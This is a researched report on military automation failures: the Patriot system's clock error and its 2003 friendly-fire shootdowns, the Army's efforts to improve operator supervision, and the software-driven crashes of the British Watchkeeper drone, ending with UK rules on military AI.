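Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from when the computer started. To predict where a Scud would be, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by one tenth. In binary, one tenth begins 0.000110011001100 and never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal. Patriot's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 bits, so the computer cut off the rest.

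The missing digits were worth about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, according to bad.technology's *Patriot Missile Floating-Point Bug Misses Incoming Scud, 28 US Soldiers Killed*. The clock ticked 36,000 times an hour, so the calculated time fell about 0.0034 seconds behind every hour. After 8 hours the computer had lost that sliver 288,000 times, and after 100 hours 3.6 million times. GAO worked out how far the error moved the range gate:

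| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. GAO elsewhere gives the speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres instead of 687. The battery would have lost the Scud at either speed. Officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours. By the same measure, the shift after 100 hours was 250 percent.

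### Two weeks of warnings

The warning came from Israel, whose forces had attached portable data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders could have done the same but feared that the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for that long, but they confirmed the error and on 16 February released software that compensated for it.

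Nobody in the office used the data to work out when the error would become dangerous. The shift grew in proportion to time, so a shift of 20 percent after 8 hours meant one of 50 percent after 20 hours. On 21 February the office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that better software was on its way. The office did not define "very long", because officials presumed that no unit would run a battery long enough to lose a target. When the Scud arrived on 25 February, Alpha Battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so it must have started by about 21 February. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

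A crew could have removed the error by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. By GAO's figures, a restart less than 20 hours before the attack would have kept the Scud inside the range gate. The new software had to come from the United States, and installing an update took a battery out of action for at least an hour or two. But an instruction to restart every few hours could have been sent as a message, as the vague warning was.

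A restart might not have saved the barracks, because GAO established why the battery did not fire, not whether an interceptor would have hit the Scud. According to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), later analysis cut Patriot's estimated success rate against Scuds from 40–50 percent to 5–10 percent. If the lower figures are right, an interceptor would probably have missed.

The Project Office later ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems. Within months of the war, the clock fault had led to both a remedy and a test, so it counted as a lesson learned under the stricter definition.

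### Confidence between the wars

The Army concluded more generally from 1991 that the automatic mode worked. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" and then reduced Patriot crews' experience and training. Meanwhile, the Pentagon spent $3 billion improving Patriot's ability to stop ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*.

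Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. He urged the developers of the system and its training to be careful with the automatic mode, without success. More than a decade later, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns. One of the inquiry's technical specialists told him it had "predicted everything that happened". This account comes from Hawley, who did not publish the paper until 2005, in a version that discussed the shootdowns. But the paper summarised other people's published research, so the Army could have learned about the problem without him.

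Tests also produced warnings. Philip Coyle, a former director of the Pentagon's operational test office, told Government Executive that joint tests had found problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. In 1995 he had reported that the services used different message formats and methods of matching tracks. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that operational tests repeatedly showed that Patriot's computer could misclassify aircraft. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes but never tested whether they could.

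The last warnings came just before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who lived with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, saw ballistic missiles that did not exist appear on its screens. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, bursting into the command post and shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly fired at a Navy F/A-18. An officer reported the false tracks to higher command every day. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them for practice. A Patriot battery in Jordan had earlier had the same problem. The Army later admitted in an internal report that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and that sharing the information could have reduced the problem.

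### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, its path matched the criteria a Patriot battery's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

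The British inquiry published its summary as the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). It lists eight contributory factors, five of which concern Patriot:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat.
- The rules of engagement did not adequately protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.
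- The Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not teach them to recognise false alarms.
- The battery was working alone. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for IFF Mode I, a simple unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.

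The Tornado's own IFF had also failed. Ground crew had tested its encrypted Mode IV before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew did not know to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. If the whole transponder had lost power, Mode I might not have helped either. The last two factors were flight routes planned without considering where the Patriots were, and misleading instructions on flying without IFF.

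The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have changed its classification if they had waited. Hawley says they had under ten seconds. The difference affects how much blame the crew deserve, because a minute is enough time to check a target's speed, but ten seconds is barely enough.

US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament the same day that there was no single cause (Caplin, 2004). The inquiry's findings support his view. A working IFF would have prevented the shot, but the battery would have remained just as dangerous to the next aircraft with a broken transponder.

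Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a long-standing critic of Patriot, doubted even the finding about IFF. He told The Register that the battery had apparently made no recording, so nobody could be certain that it had sent its query properly. That is fair, but the absence of any confirmed reply throughout the mission is better evidence of a fault in the aircraft. Postol's other objection is harder to answer. He asked how the computer could have confused the Tornado, which was flying below the speed of sound, with an anti-radiation missile, when the only one in the region flew at about twice that speed. The British finding that the criteria were too broad partly answers this.

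### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had some units put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look at each target.

In his last e-mail home, Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named American Patriots as one of his main worries (UPI, 2003). Just after midnight on 2 April, he and another Navy pilot were returning to their carrier from a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery near Karbala reported a ballistic missile to its battalion command post, which agreed. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front detected the same supposed missile and concluded that the missile was heading towards the battery. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the reports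 made the operators "increasingly confident". They treated agreement between Patriot units as confirmation, although similar radars and software could easily make the same mistake.

Central Command said that the command post then ordered two missiles launched. According to Hawley, however, the officer in charge there told the batteries to "bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Riggs's unnamed sources also describe an order to ready the launchers, followed by an automatic launch. If they and Hawley are right, the precaution introduced after the Tornado's loss had created a new way for missiles to be fired by accident.

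The accounts also differ about what the crews had seen. Central Command said they mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference with the radars produced a false missile track. The interceptor steered itself in the last seconds with its seeker, which found White's jet nearby.

A battery about 100 miles to the south nearly shot down the other F/A-18, according to Riggs. It was farther from the supposed target and had more time, so when ordered to launch, its officers checked the flight data first and held their fire. The next day, the screens of the battery that had killed White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and was allowed to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. This suggests that a crew can quickly learn to distrust a machine after it kills somebody. Riggs had left the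 unit before the shootdown, and none of its data recorders were working, so these details depend on what soldiers told him.

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission. Iraq launched no more of them at areas Patriot was defending, so it is unknown whether the ban would have let any through. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

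Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its findings on White's death, and said nobody would face discipline. According to Hawley, an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer in the command post because he could have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### A substantial success or an unacceptable failure

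The Army judged Patriot mainly by how well it defended against missiles. In December 2004 the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* reported that Patriot had destroyed all nine ballistic missiles it engaged and had undoubtedly saved many lives. The statement described the shootdowns as "two unfortunate incidents". It listed improvements the Army had already made, including satellite radios at battalion command posts, new tactics, and software that better identified and classified aircraft. It also said operators received "extensive training in a highly realistic, joint service environment".

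The Army's own investigators had been much more critical of training. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the Army board considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. In a briefing on the shootdowns prepared within months of the war, the Center for Army Lessons Learned also noted that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that their skill at tracking aircraft had "atrophied". The Center advised crews to operate Patriot manually and not to leave any battery on its own.

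The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the defence secretary, agreed that Patriot's missile defence had been "a substantial success" but described three shortcomings. Mode IV IFF, which identifies friendly aircraft, had performed very poorly. This was "not exactly a surprise" because exercises had shown the same thing, and the panel was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust repair. Air-defence units also shared information so badly that a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but crews in Iraq faced nine missiles and some 41,000 friendly sorties.

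That ratio made even a rare error dangerous. If the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false missiles over 41,000 sorties, alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screens would then be friendly aircraft. A crew who had seen the system identify thousands of aircraft correctly would reasonably think it reliable, but would be wrong to trust its next missile alarm.

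The Army's nine out of nine and Hawley's figure for friendly fire come from the same war. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few to establish a reliable rate, and only about one sortie in 20,000 ended in a Patriot shootdown. But the 18 percent is more useful than the per-sortie rate to a crew about to fire, because it covers only the cases in which a Patriot launched.

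### Supervising a machine that is usually right

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how such mistakes had become possible. In an e-mail, he described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiries, interviewing specialists and watching crews train.

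The team found that Patriot's designers had automated functions without thinking enough about the people who would supervise them. Operators had to handle whatever the computer could not, and the Army had paid little attention to whether they could. Their hardest task was to notice when the computer was wrong. People are poor at this because their attention fades when nothing unusual happens for hours. Each correct decision by the machine also gives them less reason to check the next. Operators who seldom make decisions themselves lose practice and are slower to understand what is happening when they suddenly have to take over.

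Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe the resulting Catch-22, in which designers use a computer because it can do the job better than a person, then rely on a person to overrule its mistakes. Patriot's training and culture made overruling the system harder, because the Army taught crews to trust it and trained them with routine drills, which they could pass without ever having to question a symbol on the screen.

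Hawley's team gave Vane two recommendations in October 2004. The first was to give operators real control, so that soldiers, not the computer, made the final decision to fire. By the team's standard, an operator who approves a launch only because the computer recommends it is not in control. The second was to develop much more expert crews, who could judge unfamiliar situations and not just carry out drills. The Defense Science Board independently reached similar conclusions. Its agreement matters because Hawley studies human performance and might be expected to find the answer in his own field.

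Vane's colleagues asked how specialists had missed these problems during 20 years of work on fitting Patriot to its users. Hawley's team reviewed the assessments and test reports from the mid-1980s onwards. Some of the human problems had begun to appear in earlier test results, but the specialists had kept studying the layout of screens and controls while the operator's job changed. The reports contained no discussion of whether operators could still control the system or how much expertise they needed, and no mention of the *Vincennes*. When a test did expose a human problem, officials usually called it a training issue to be fixed later, but mostly did not fix it. Hawley includes his own profession in this criticism.

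### Applying the recommendations

The Army kept the team on for about five more years to help apply its advice. A large software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, was meant to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. The Army also tried a new battalion fire centre, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, so that two people in a van would no longer fight the battle alone.

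An Army unit prepared to test both changes between the autumn of 2005 and the summer of 2006. Hawley's team watched the unit complete its training events without reaching the required standard. In the test, simulated friendly fire and the conditions that cause it, such as lost or wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent". Because the crews were poorly prepared, it was unclear how much of the trouble came from the software. Hawley describes enormous pressure to pass the upgrade anyway and correct the problems later. The request to release the upgrade largely left out the human problems.

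Army procedure made that outcome likely. If a test reveals a fault in equipment, the programme manager must produce a "get well" plan as a condition of release, and the evaluator monitors progress. But the evaluator in this case believed he had no authority to demand a plan for training. The Army's schools belonged to one command and its operational units to others, and neither had to respond to his findings. The Army could therefore identify faults in training and still release the equipment without correcting them.

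*Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article by Hawley in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the Army had added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly before Patriot fires. This replaced the improvised use of standby and removed the hazard that had probably led to White's death. Hawley's team had also run a trial course in which expert instructors put crews through increasingly difficult problems. The results were good, and units could then acquire the extra training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

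The Army's personnel system also kept moving operators on before they became properly competent, which takes several years of full-time work. J. Michael Gilmore, who directed the Pentagon's operational test office at the time, found in Patriot's latest test that the system required a level of skill that "exceeds the current Army training standard". Army evaluators had reached the same conclusion about the 2006 upgrade.

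By 2017 Hawley thought the most important lasting change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. More people checked a decision to fire, and trainees practised on incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question the computer's classification. But courses were not substantially longer, and crews still did not stay in their jobs long enough. In operational tests of new software, the same kinds of errors as in 2003 still occurred, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley had become more pessimistic. He doubted whether any training could make people reliable supervisors of such a system, and warned that Patriot with a poorly trained crew was in practice fully automatic.

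### Which faults the Army could mend

Patriot's history partly supports the claim that armies repair software quickly and leave faults in training and staffing alone. The Project Office corrected the clock in five days, while Hawley made much the same complaints about crews in 2017 as in 2004. But the computer's misidentification of aircraft as missiles was also largely a software fault, and it appeared in tests before 2003, in the 2006 test and in later ones. Some changes in human behaviour also took only days. Commanders put launchers on standby and the Air Force withdrew permission to fire without having to wait for a contractor.

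The clock error was easy to fix because it had a single cause that anyone could reproduce by leaving the system on, and because the office that received the warning also controlled the software. The classification errors had no single wrong number to correct. The British inquiry called for narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, but criteria that are too narrow could let a real one through. Longer training costs money every year and needs the agreement of several commands, none of which is accountable to the people who find the fault. The orders restricting Patriot needed only a commander's authority and took effect in days, but they left the underlying errors in place.

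Britain's plan for the Tornado's IFF was specific enough to carry out. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of failure and an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, and the Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that work on the inquiry's recommendations was under way. The wider problem of identifying friendly aircraft involves every service and ally, and it has lasted much longer. The failures on the *Gettysburg* in 2024 are one example, though they involved a different system. In August 2024, Ukraine was investigating the loss of an F-16 to one of its own Patriots, according to a headline carried in DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in "Friendly Fire"*.

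In other recent cases, people have misidentified aircraft when doing the shooting themselves. US officials at first blamed Kuwaiti air defences for the loss of the three F-15Es in March 2026. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later described reports, which Central Command had not confirmed, that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles. On 4 December 2026 another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 in the Middle East, in what the military called "incorrect targeting" (Phillips, 2026). Giving operators the final decision, as Hawley recommended, prevents a computer from firing on its own, but the operators still need a reliable way to tell whose aircraft it is.

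## Crashes of the British Army's Watchkeeper drone

The software in Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone, misjudged whether the drone had landed. Between October 2014 and June 2018 the Army and the manufacturer, Thales UK, lost five of the 54 aircraft, and the landing software played a part in three of the crashes. Investigators warned the Ministry of Defence about the software in February 2015, after the first crash. Almost nine months after the warning, a second drone crashed for nearly the same reason.

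### How the software recognised a landing

Watchkeeper was 6.5 metres long, had an 11-metre wingspan and carried cameras and radar. Its crew sat in a container on the ground. They sent commands such as "land" or "abort", and a flight computer, not the crew, moved the control surfaces (Defence Safety Authority, *Watchkeeper 006*, 2016).

Many aircraft detect a landing with a switch on the undercarriage that closes under the aircraft's weight. A Watchkeeper prototype had one, but Thales replaced it with software. Such switches had sometimes failed on the Hermes 450, the drone Watchkeeper was based on, and the Army wanted to use rough airstrips that were likely to damage them. The finished drone still had a switch on its nose wheel, which stopped the radar and laser from operating on the ground, but the flight computer did not use it to decide whether the drone had landed.

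The software applied three tests:

1. **Height.** Laser altimeters under the fuselage had to read less than 1 metre for a tenth of a second. The computer then began looking for a touchdown.
2. **Jolt.** When the main wheels hit a runway, the impact pushes the aircraft upwards while its nose drops. The computer took a measure of acceleration, in metres per second squared, and subtracted the rate at which the nose was rising or falling, in degrees per second. If the result stayed above 7 for a tenth of a second, the computer registered a touch.
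3. **Bounce.** The computer checked whether the drone had bounced and waited for the acceleration to settle. It then recorded "on ground" and did not go back on that.

The second test mixed two units, so the 7 did not measure any physical quantity. A drone whose nose dropped fast enough could pass the test without hitting anything.

After the computer recorded a landing, it moved the tail surfaces to push the nose down, so that the front wheel would grip the runway and steer. When the drone was still in the air, this movement put it into a dive.

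As a safeguard, the drone's computer would abandon a landing and go round again for any of 20 reasons. One was that the drone had not started rolling freely within 2.8 seconds of the first low altimeter reading. Crews could override some of these aborts individually, although two of the overrides were swapped, so that each did the other's job, which was a known fault. Crews could also select a "master override", which cancelled all 20 automatic aborts and left only the crew's own abort button.

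### Two false landings

The first drone, WK031, crashed at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth, on 16 October 2014. According to FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed*, its crew doubted that the laser altimeters would work properly over a wet runway. They set the computer to ignore disagreements between the altimeters and then selected the master override. In that mode, an altimeter fault made the computer start checking for touchdown at 20 metres instead of 1. A gust of wind moved the drone in a way that met the computer's test for the jolt of landing, so the tail pushed the nose down while the drone was still in the air.

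The inquiry found that the computer had functioned "as designed but not as intended". The US Navy had used almost the same phrase about Aegis in 1988, to say that the machine was not at fault. Air Marshal Dick Garwood, who headed the Defence Safety Authority, agreed with the inquiry and called the computer's logic "not fit for purpose", according to International Business Times' *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*.

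WK006 crashed at Boscombe Down, in Wiltshire, on 2 November 2015. It had taken off that morning in fog, with visibility of 150 metres, to give two newly qualified operators some practice. By mid-afternoon the fog had not cleared and the ground radar that normally guided landings had failed, so the drone had to use GPS. On the first approach the altimeters' laser beams reflected off cloud just below the drone, and the computer took this for ground half a metre away. The 2.8 seconds ran out and it aborted the landing. The second approach ended in the same way, except that this time the computer also registered a false touch. The crew then selected the master override, and the Defence Safety Authority reconstructed what followed from the computer's records:

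| Time | Height | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46.0 | 362 feet | Altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 metres because of cloud |
| 15:49:47.2 | | The drone dips to join its glide path; the computer registers a touch |
| 15:49:48.8 | | Time runs out, but the master override cancels the abort |
| 15:49:49.5 | 325 feet | The computer records "on ground" |
| 15:50:25.5 | 136 feet | The computer finds the altimeter readings inconsistent and rejects both altimeters |
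| 15:50:46.3 | 23 feet | The computer starts its landing routine and skips straight to the steps for a drone on the runway |
| 15:50:48.0 | 0 | The drone hits the ground with its nose 35 degrees down |

The drone therefore flew for 58.5 seconds after the computer had recorded it as being on the ground. For the last 22.5 of those seconds, the computer had rejected the altimeter readings that led to the mistake, but nothing in the software made it recheck whether the drone was on the ground. The altimeters' manufacturer gave their maximum range as 80 metres, and the drone was about 110 metres up when it began using them, so no reading at that height could have been a true measurement of the ground. Comparing the readings with the drone's GPS or air-pressure altitude would have exposed the error.

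The inquiry named the cloud, the use of the altimeters at that height and the flawed software as the three causes. It listed the crew's decision to select the master override among 11 contributory factors and considered it premature. By the inquiry's figures, the drone had enough fuel for about seven more hours, so the crew could have waited for better weather or asked Thales for advice. But their slot on the runway was about to end, darkness was approaching, and they thought the air traffic controllers were losing patience. (Nothing on the recordings supports that last impression.)

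The crew also had poor information. The technical manual described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, and the document authorising it for service set no limits on landing in cloud. Crews had come to treat as normal a low-cloud procedure that included overriding one of the safeguards. Thales had restricted landings in such cloud at West Wales since 2013, but had told neither the Army's operators nor the ministry's airworthiness official. Garwood called the instructions "woefully inadequate" in comments that the Defence Safety Authority (2016) published with the findings.

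### Who answers for a British military aircraft

Garwood could criticise the ministry and its contractor in public because of an earlier accident. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 men aboard died. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, published a review of the loss that named individuals as well as organisations. He found that the formal assessment of the Nimrod's safety was so poor that it missed the fire hazard, and that years of cuts and reorganisation had distracted the ministry from safety.

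Haddon-Cave recommended a single airworthiness regulator for the services and the procurement organisation. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* records that the government agreed in principle, and the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) opened in 2010. In 2015 it became part of the Defence Safety Authority, which combines seven regulators with an accident investigation branch, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *Annual Assurance Report*.

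The reforms also made "duty holders" personally answerable for the risks to life from flying. For Watchkeeper, the operating duty holder was the commander of Joint Helicopter Command, and a more junior delivery duty holder supervised the Army's flying. Duty holders must support the authority's inquiry panels and "act upon" their recommendations, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiries and Non-Statutory Inquiries*. The ministry publishes many of the reports, with some passages blacked out. The WK006 report makes 58 recommendations, each addressed to the holder of a particular post.

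The duty holder system is stronger than the lessons database described in NATO's handbook, where a headquarters can note a problem and archive it. However, a duty holder controls flying but not software. Watchkeeper's duty holder could ground the drone but needed four other parties to repair it. Thales held design authority, and Elbit Systems, an Israeli company, owned the specification for the flight computer. A project team in the ministry's procurement organisation managed the contract, and another official was responsible for delivering the programme.

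### The warning that stalled

In February 2015, before their final report, the investigators of the first crash issued formal safety advice about the software through the head of the Military Aviation Authority. The project team judged that the advice concerned "capability" and not safety. The team expected any similar crash to happen on the runway, where it was unlikely to hurt anyone, and thought the same weather was unlikely to recur. The Army resumed flying in March.

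The team's view of the danger to people was reasonable. WK006 did crash on the runway and injured nobody, and Garwood accepted that the risk to life had probably remained low. An army can reasonably take risks with a drone that it would not take with a crew. But Garwood wrote that weighing danger to people against the loss of aircraft was the operating duty holder's job. The prediction about the weather was also too narrow, because it depended on the next false landing having the same trigger as the first. A gust triggered the first, but the drone's own manoeuvre above cloud triggered the second.

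Thales suggested several changes, including modified altimeters, a physical landing switch, and removing or changing the search for a touchdown when a crew had selected the master override. Either of the last two would probably have saved WK006. None was simple to introduce. The project team decided to wait for the inquiry's report, while Thales waited for instructions from the team. The team had no active independent safety adviser between the end of January and May 2015, while it was considering the warning. No rule required the team to reply formally to the warning. The WK006 panel later recommended that the Defence Safety Authority consider setting a deadline for such replies.

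The report that the team was waiting for, the Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016), came out nine months after WK006 crashed. Investigators had identified the problem and the manufacturer had proposed remedies well before that second accident, but nobody acted on what lessons officers call a "lesson identified".

Besides a corrected landing routine, the second panel wanted the project team to obtain a full description of the flight computer's logic and find every situation in which the drone could register a landing while still in the air. The panel could read the specification only under the companies' supervision. Garwood wrote that the panel never understood the software well enough to say whether other dangerous conditions existed.

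### Three more crashes

Two more drones crashed into Cardigan Bay within seven weeks in early 2017, and neither was landing. One of them, WK042, crashed on 3 February during a test of a new ice-detection system. Moisture built up in one of its airspeed sensors, and the automated flight system malfunctioned and let the drone stall, according to the Cambrian News' *Military inquiry after drone crashed into sea*. Watchkeeper had two such sensors so that it could survive the failure of one. An extensive underwater search found no wreckage, but fragments later turned up on the shore.

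WK043 crashed on 24 March, about 20 minutes into a training flight in fair weather. Royal Artillery pilots were flying it under instruction from Thales. The inquiry blamed a computer failure and found that inadequate training had contributed, according to the Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds*. The Army grounded the rest of the fleet for four months.

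The fifth loss involved the reverse of the original fault, because the drone had landed but its computer did not register the landing. On 13 June 2018 WK050 touched down too far along the runway at Aberporth and veered to the right. Near the end of the runway it aborted the landing, increased engine power and climbed. The pilot cut the engine at about 12 metres. Forces News reported that the drone then glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres beyond its intended landing point. A primary school less than a mile away was holding its sports day.

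The official report concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident," according to UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*. That is true in a narrow sense, since the drone was climbing away and might have attempted another landing. But the pilot had only a moment to react to an aircraft that had swerved, failed to stop and taken off again, so the missed landing is at least as good an explanation. It also weakens the project team's 2015 assumption that wreckage from landing faults would stay on the runway.

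Tests strict enough to prevent the software from detecting a landing while the aircraft is still flying are more likely to miss a real landing. There is no published evidence that a correction after the first two crashes led to the third landing error, and press accounts do not give the version of the software WK050 was using.

It is also difficult to establish which recommendations were still open when the later drones crashed. The ministry published the WK006 report on 15 December 2016, only seven weeks before it lost WK042, so most of the recommended work can hardly have been finished. The two reports on the 2017 crashes included criticism from Lieutenant General Richard Felton, who had left his post as head of the Defence Safety Authority by the time they came out. Janes quotes him as faulting both Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". Before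 either drone was lost, Garwood's panel had asked the project team to correct this lack of understanding, so that important item had certainly not been resolved.

### What publication and named responsibility achieved

The published inquiries let outsiders see that the first two crashes had the same underlying cause. The WK006 report gives the software's thresholds, the altimeter readings and the time of each decision to a tenth of a second. It also records how the project team handled the earlier warning, which a force keen to protect its reputation would have left out. The US Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in its account of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, and none of the 1942 torpedo investigations was public.

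Publication was much too slow to protect the next aircraft, however:

| Drone | Crash | Main fault | Report became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WK031 | 16 October 2014 | False landing after a gust | August 2016 | 22 months |
| WK006 | 2 November 2015 | False landing above cloud | December 2016 | 13 months |
| WK042 | 3 February 2017 | Stall after a sensor fault | April 2019 | 26 months |
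| WK043 | 24 March 2017 | Computer failure | April 2019 | 25 months |
| WK050 | 13 June 2018 | Missed landing, then engine cut | 2019 | About a year |

The inquiries started promptly. The panel on WK042 met 12 days after the crash, according to the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019). It submitted its provisional report in April 2018, but the public waited another year for the findings. The report on WK050 came out only after a freedom of information request. A long investigation is defensible when the evidence is at the bottom of the sea or inside another company's software. It does less harm if people act on interim warnings, but in these cases they had not.

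Making named people responsible for risk also achieved less than the designers of that system probably hoped. In November 2015, a Watchkeeper qualification was "desirable" for 11 senior or supervisory posts, but nobody in those posts had one. The officer supervising flying on the day of the crash was not qualified on the drone and learned of the landing problems only when it crashed. He had to rely on the captain and a civilian contractor, neither of whom met all the requirements for recent practice. People in that position can accept formal responsibility for a machine without being able to judge its risks. Garwood found "a lack of air or aviation mindedness at every turn" and noted that some of the same problems had appeared in lessons from the Hermes 450 in 2011. The head of the Army responded by moving Watchkeeper under Joint Helicopter Command, which Garwood welcomed as a great step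 forward but not an instant solution.

Thales won the Watchkeeper contract in 2005, and the Army expected to start using the drone in 2010. The programme was late partly because certifying the software was harder than expected. The new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, confirmed the design's airworthiness in September 2013, and the Army began flying the drone in 2014. These checks had not caught a landing test that relied on an altimeter beyond its range.

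### Cost, retirement and the rules for AI

By late 2017 Britain had spent more than £1.2 billion on Watchkeeper over 12 years, according to The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017). Two years earlier, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found that the fleet had flown 146 hours on active duty, or about six days. That is a poor return, although much of the money paid for equipment and development that would have served a longer campaign.

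The ministry defended the drone as useful and said it was correcting the faults. *desider* (2014), the procurement organisation DE&S's own magazine, reported that the first operator to fly the drone over Afghanistan called its capability "amazing". After the fifth crash, the ministry said it had taken action on the problems. Even Garwood, the programme's sharpest official critic, limited his comments to the automatic landing system. He thought the system worked as designed in good weather and that engineers could fix the software. He wrote that the organisational faults would be "less easy to put right".

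In November 2024 John Healey, the defence secretary, announced that he was retiring Watchkeeper early, along with several older ships and helicopters. He said that technology had overtaken it. By then cheap drones had transformed the war in Ukraine, and an Army that expects to lose hundreds of drones has less reason to pay £6 million for each. The crashes probably counted against Watchkeeper, but Healey did not give them as the reason. In 2025 the Army began looking for a replacement under the name Project Corvus. It is not publicly known whether the inquiries influenced its requirements.

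The ministry issued its main rules on military AI in the same month as Healey's announcement. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, also known as JSP 936, requires defence organisations to manage the risks of an AI system from design to disposal. People must remain responsible for what the system does, and senior officers must oversee its responsible use in each of the ministry's main organisations. This arrangement clearly resembles the duty holder system, probably more because of the Nimrod crash than because of Watchkeeper.

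Watchkeeper is a useful test of those rules because its software was much easier to examine than a modern AI system. The software followed written instructions, so when it failed, investigators could find the instruction responsible, check it against the recorded data and recommend a change. Even so, the officers responsible for the drone did not know how it decided that it had landed, and investigators could not rule out further faults of the same kind. A trained neural network has no such list of instructions for an inquiry to read. An officer responsible for one will need independent tests, access to the developer's data and the authority to stop using the system while the developer works on a fault.

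## Rules written before an accident: the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive and AI guidance

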